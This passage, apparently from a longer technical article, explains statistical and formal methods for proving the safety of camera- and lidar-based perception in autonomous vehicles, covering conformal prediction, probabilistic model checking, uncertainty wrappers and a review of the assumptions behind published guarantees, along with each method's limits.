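An error level of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 encounters. With fewer, the limit is infinite and the car could never rely on an estimate. Even with that many, there is a 37% chance that the true error rate for this calibration set is above one in a million. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than that, the engineers need about three million encounters, as many as for a failure-free test.

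Errors also add up over time. Suppose the engineers calibrate each distance estimate separately, with a 1% error level, and the car makes 100 estimates in ten seconds. The union bound says that the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Here that sum is 100 × 1% = 100%, so the bound is uninformative. The actual probability of at least one error in ten seconds is about 63% if the errors are independent, but only 1% if they always occur together.

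For the union bound to give 1% over the whole period, each estimate needs an error level of 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. The score in step 2 avoids this problem because it covers the whole encounter. But a 1% error level per encounter is still far too high for a car that meets 20 pedestrians an hour.

### Different limits for different positions

Overestimating the distance to the pedestrian by five metres does no harm at 60 metres but is unsafe at 16 metres. A single error bound for all distances may therefore be too large for the proof to succeed, even if the detector is accurate enough at short distances.

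*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the vehicle's possible states into regions and calculates a separate limit on perception error for each. A search algorithm chooses the regions, favouring small limits where the vehicle spends much of its time. The regions share the total allowed probability of exceeding a limit, so the union bound adds up a few regions instead of all the time steps. Reachability analysis then calculates every state the vehicle could reach while the errors stay within these limits. If none of those states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe with at least the chosen probability.

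They tested this on two systems. One is Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to swing back and forth to climb a hill, with a network that estimates its position from images. The other is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to turn a corner. For each system, they collected 4,000 runs, used half to set the regions and limits, and tested the limits on the other half. The target was 95% coverage of whole runs. The table compares limits that depend on position with the best results from an earlier method, whose limits depend on the time step. Smaller reachable sets make it easier to prove that the vehicle avoids unsafe states.

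| | Mountain Car, by position | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by position | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the limits | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Hours of verification | 256 | 48 | 213 | 196 |

The new method reduced the reachable sets by 21% for Mountain Car, but took five times as much computing time. For the racing car, it reduced them by less than 1% and increased the proven distance to the walls from 20 centimetres to about 21.

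The guarantee requires new runs to have the same distribution of starting states and perception errors as the calibration runs. Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to test the method on images that differed from the network's training data. But they blurred the calibration images too, so the test does not show what happens if conditions change after calibration. The reachability analysis also assumes that the controller is fixed and that engineers know how the vehicle moves. The model of the racing car leaves out slipping.

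The researchers collected the runs with the same controller they wanted to verify. A different controller might take the vehicle through other positions, where the perception errors could be larger, so engineers may have to recalibrate after changing the controller.

The demonstrated error level is also far from what a car needs. A 95% guarantee for a five-second turn allows the limits to fail in one turn in 20. If engineers wanted a failure rate of one in a million and divided it equally among seven regions, they would need about seven million calibration runs through each region.

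### Checking whether a proof applies in new surroundings

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate how likely a safety proof is to still apply in a new environment. They divide the vehicle's possible states into tiles and record how often the perception software gives each estimate in each tile. From these frequencies, they calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile. A model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events in a model, then finds the lowest probability of safe operation consistent with the intervals. Finally, the researchers collect data in the new environment and use Bayesian inference to estimate how likely the probabilities there are to lie within the original intervals.

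The result is a nested claim, such as "with 75% confidence that the model fits the new environment, the vehicle is safe in at least 58% of runs". These figures are close to those for one test system, a simulated agent that has to reach a point without hitting a barrier. In unchanged surroundings, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs in each of four datasets, but the model checker guaranteed a success rate of only 58%. The confidence that the model still fitted was between 65% and 78%. By the zero-failure formula, 1,000 successful runs alone would support a success rate of at least 99.7%, with 95% confidence.

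The method did detect large changes. In ten environments where the researchers strongly biased the agent's perception, the agent succeeded in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs, and the method gave zero confidence that the model fitted. The researchers left out smaller biases because they could not establish whether the model still applied, so the results do not show how well the method detects a gradual change.

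The guaranteed success rate also depends heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate comparison, it was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide. Both can be valid lower bounds for the same system, but only the second is useful.

For Mountain Car, Peper and colleagues report a guaranteed success rate of 99.91% from two starting states, both with the car already well up the hill and moving at or near its top speed. They acknowledge that larger systems need too much computation.

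The method leaves two gaps that matter for a safety claim. First, the researchers use the median confidence over all tiles as the figure for the whole system, because tiles with little data would make the lowest value too small to be informative. The model may therefore fit poorly in up to half of the tiles, including those where the vehicle is close to an obstacle. Second, the proof requires the model to fit in every tile, which high confidence in each tile does not ensure. If the model had an independent 99.9% chance of fitting in each of 576 tiles, it would have only a 56% chance of fitting in all of them.

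The model also assumes that the error at each step depends only on the current tile and not on earlier errors. Glare that hides a pedestrian for a whole second violates this assumption. Geng and colleagues' method allows for such glare, because it calibrates on whole runs and lets the errors within a run depend on one another.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A car can drive more cautiously if it can detect when its current estimate is unreliable. An uncertainty wrapper is software that adds an error probability to each output of a network while the system is running. Kläs and Sembach proposed it in 2019, according to SafeTRANS's workshop programme. The wrapper treats the network as a black box, so it works with any kind of network.

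*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes the wrapper's two parts. A decision tree sorts inputs by quality, for example by light and rain, into groups with similar error rates. A scope model estimates the probability that someone is using the network outside its intended application. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector that checks whether the car's GPS position is within the area the detector was designed for.

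Suppose a calibration set contains 27,000 independent cases from dry days and 600 from rainy nights, and the detector made no errors in either group. The zero-failure formula then lets the wrapper report an error probability of at most one in 9,000 on dry days and one in 200 on rainy nights, each with 95% confidence. The car can slow down in response to the higher figure. If the car also has a 1% chance of being outside its intended area, and the engineers count every output there as wrong, the figure for a rainy night rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

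Every split leaves less data in each group, as with any results reported separately by situation. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to give a joint estimate for several measurements from the same source, whose errors may be correlated.

Conditions missing from the calibration data are a more serious problem. A decision tree assigns every input to one of its groups, even if the data contained nothing similar. If the calibration set contains no snow, the tree may put a snowy afternoon in the same group as dry days and give it an error probability of one in 9,000.

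The scope model can prevent this if the engineers thought of snow and the car can measure it. It cannot detect a condition that the car's measurements don't reflect, so for the pedestrian in front of the illuminated advertising screen, the wrapper would report the usual error probability for a dry night.

### Which premises remain

These methods change the four premises of a test-based claim, but they do not remove the need for representative data.

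| Premise | What the proof provides | What still depends on data |
|---|---|---|
| Testers record failures correctly | It shows which perception errors are harmless | Testers need the true distance in every calibration case |
| Tests come from the operational profile | It covers every permitted speed and position, however rare | Perception errors must have the same distribution in use |
| Trials are independent | It covers any sequence of errors within the limit | A confident claim about future encounters needs independent calibration encounters |
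| The system in use is the system tested | Engineers can verify a new controller without counting collisions again | A new network needs new calibration data, and a new controller may need them too |

The first row is an advantage over counting label errors. In the braking example, engineers do not have to argue about whether a one-metre overestimate counts as a failure, because the proof shows that the car stops anyway. But if the reference omits the same pedestrians that the detector misses, the calibration set lacks its largest errors and the limit is too low.

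The proof also assumes that the model of the vehicle is correct. If the car in the example can brake at only 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 19.3 metres to stop. It starts braking no more than 18 metres from the pedestrian, so it would hit her even if it measured her distance exactly. Engineers can check this assumption with brake tests, as they can with simulated braking.

### What published guarantees assume

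*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines how often researchers state such premises. It reviews 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 about machines controlled by software, and extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. The reviewers labelled each assumption by topic, sometimes with several labels. Ruchkin also co-wrote the papers on state-dependent limits and on new surroundings.

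| Topic of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model, including neural networks | 53.8% |
| External conditions, such as other road users, faults and outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, starting states and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, accounting for 27% of guarantee labels, but assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. Assumptions about how a neural network behaves were also rare. Many safety guarantees held only from particular starting states, as in the Mountain Car results.

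The low share does not prove the other guarantees wrong. Some of the systems may not use learned perception, and some papers may include sensor errors in a general assumption about the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their broad label for models may include such papers. They also selected papers with explicit guarantees, mostly from control and verification, so papers about perception are probably under-represented.

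Still, anyone applying a published guarantee to a real car needs to know what it assumes about the car's perception. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay as a good example. Its safety guarantee holds only if the sensors lose at most a stated number of measurements in any sequence of a given length. An engineer can check that limit against recorded data, unlike an unstated assumption that the sensors work well.

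Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on sensor noise, lost measurements and delay, as well as the minimum detection rate for safety-critical objects. They also recommend reporting how the guarantee changes if perception is worse than assumed. In the braking example, the car stops 0.8 metres short of the pedestrian if it overestimates the distance to her by two metres, but hits her if it overestimates by three.
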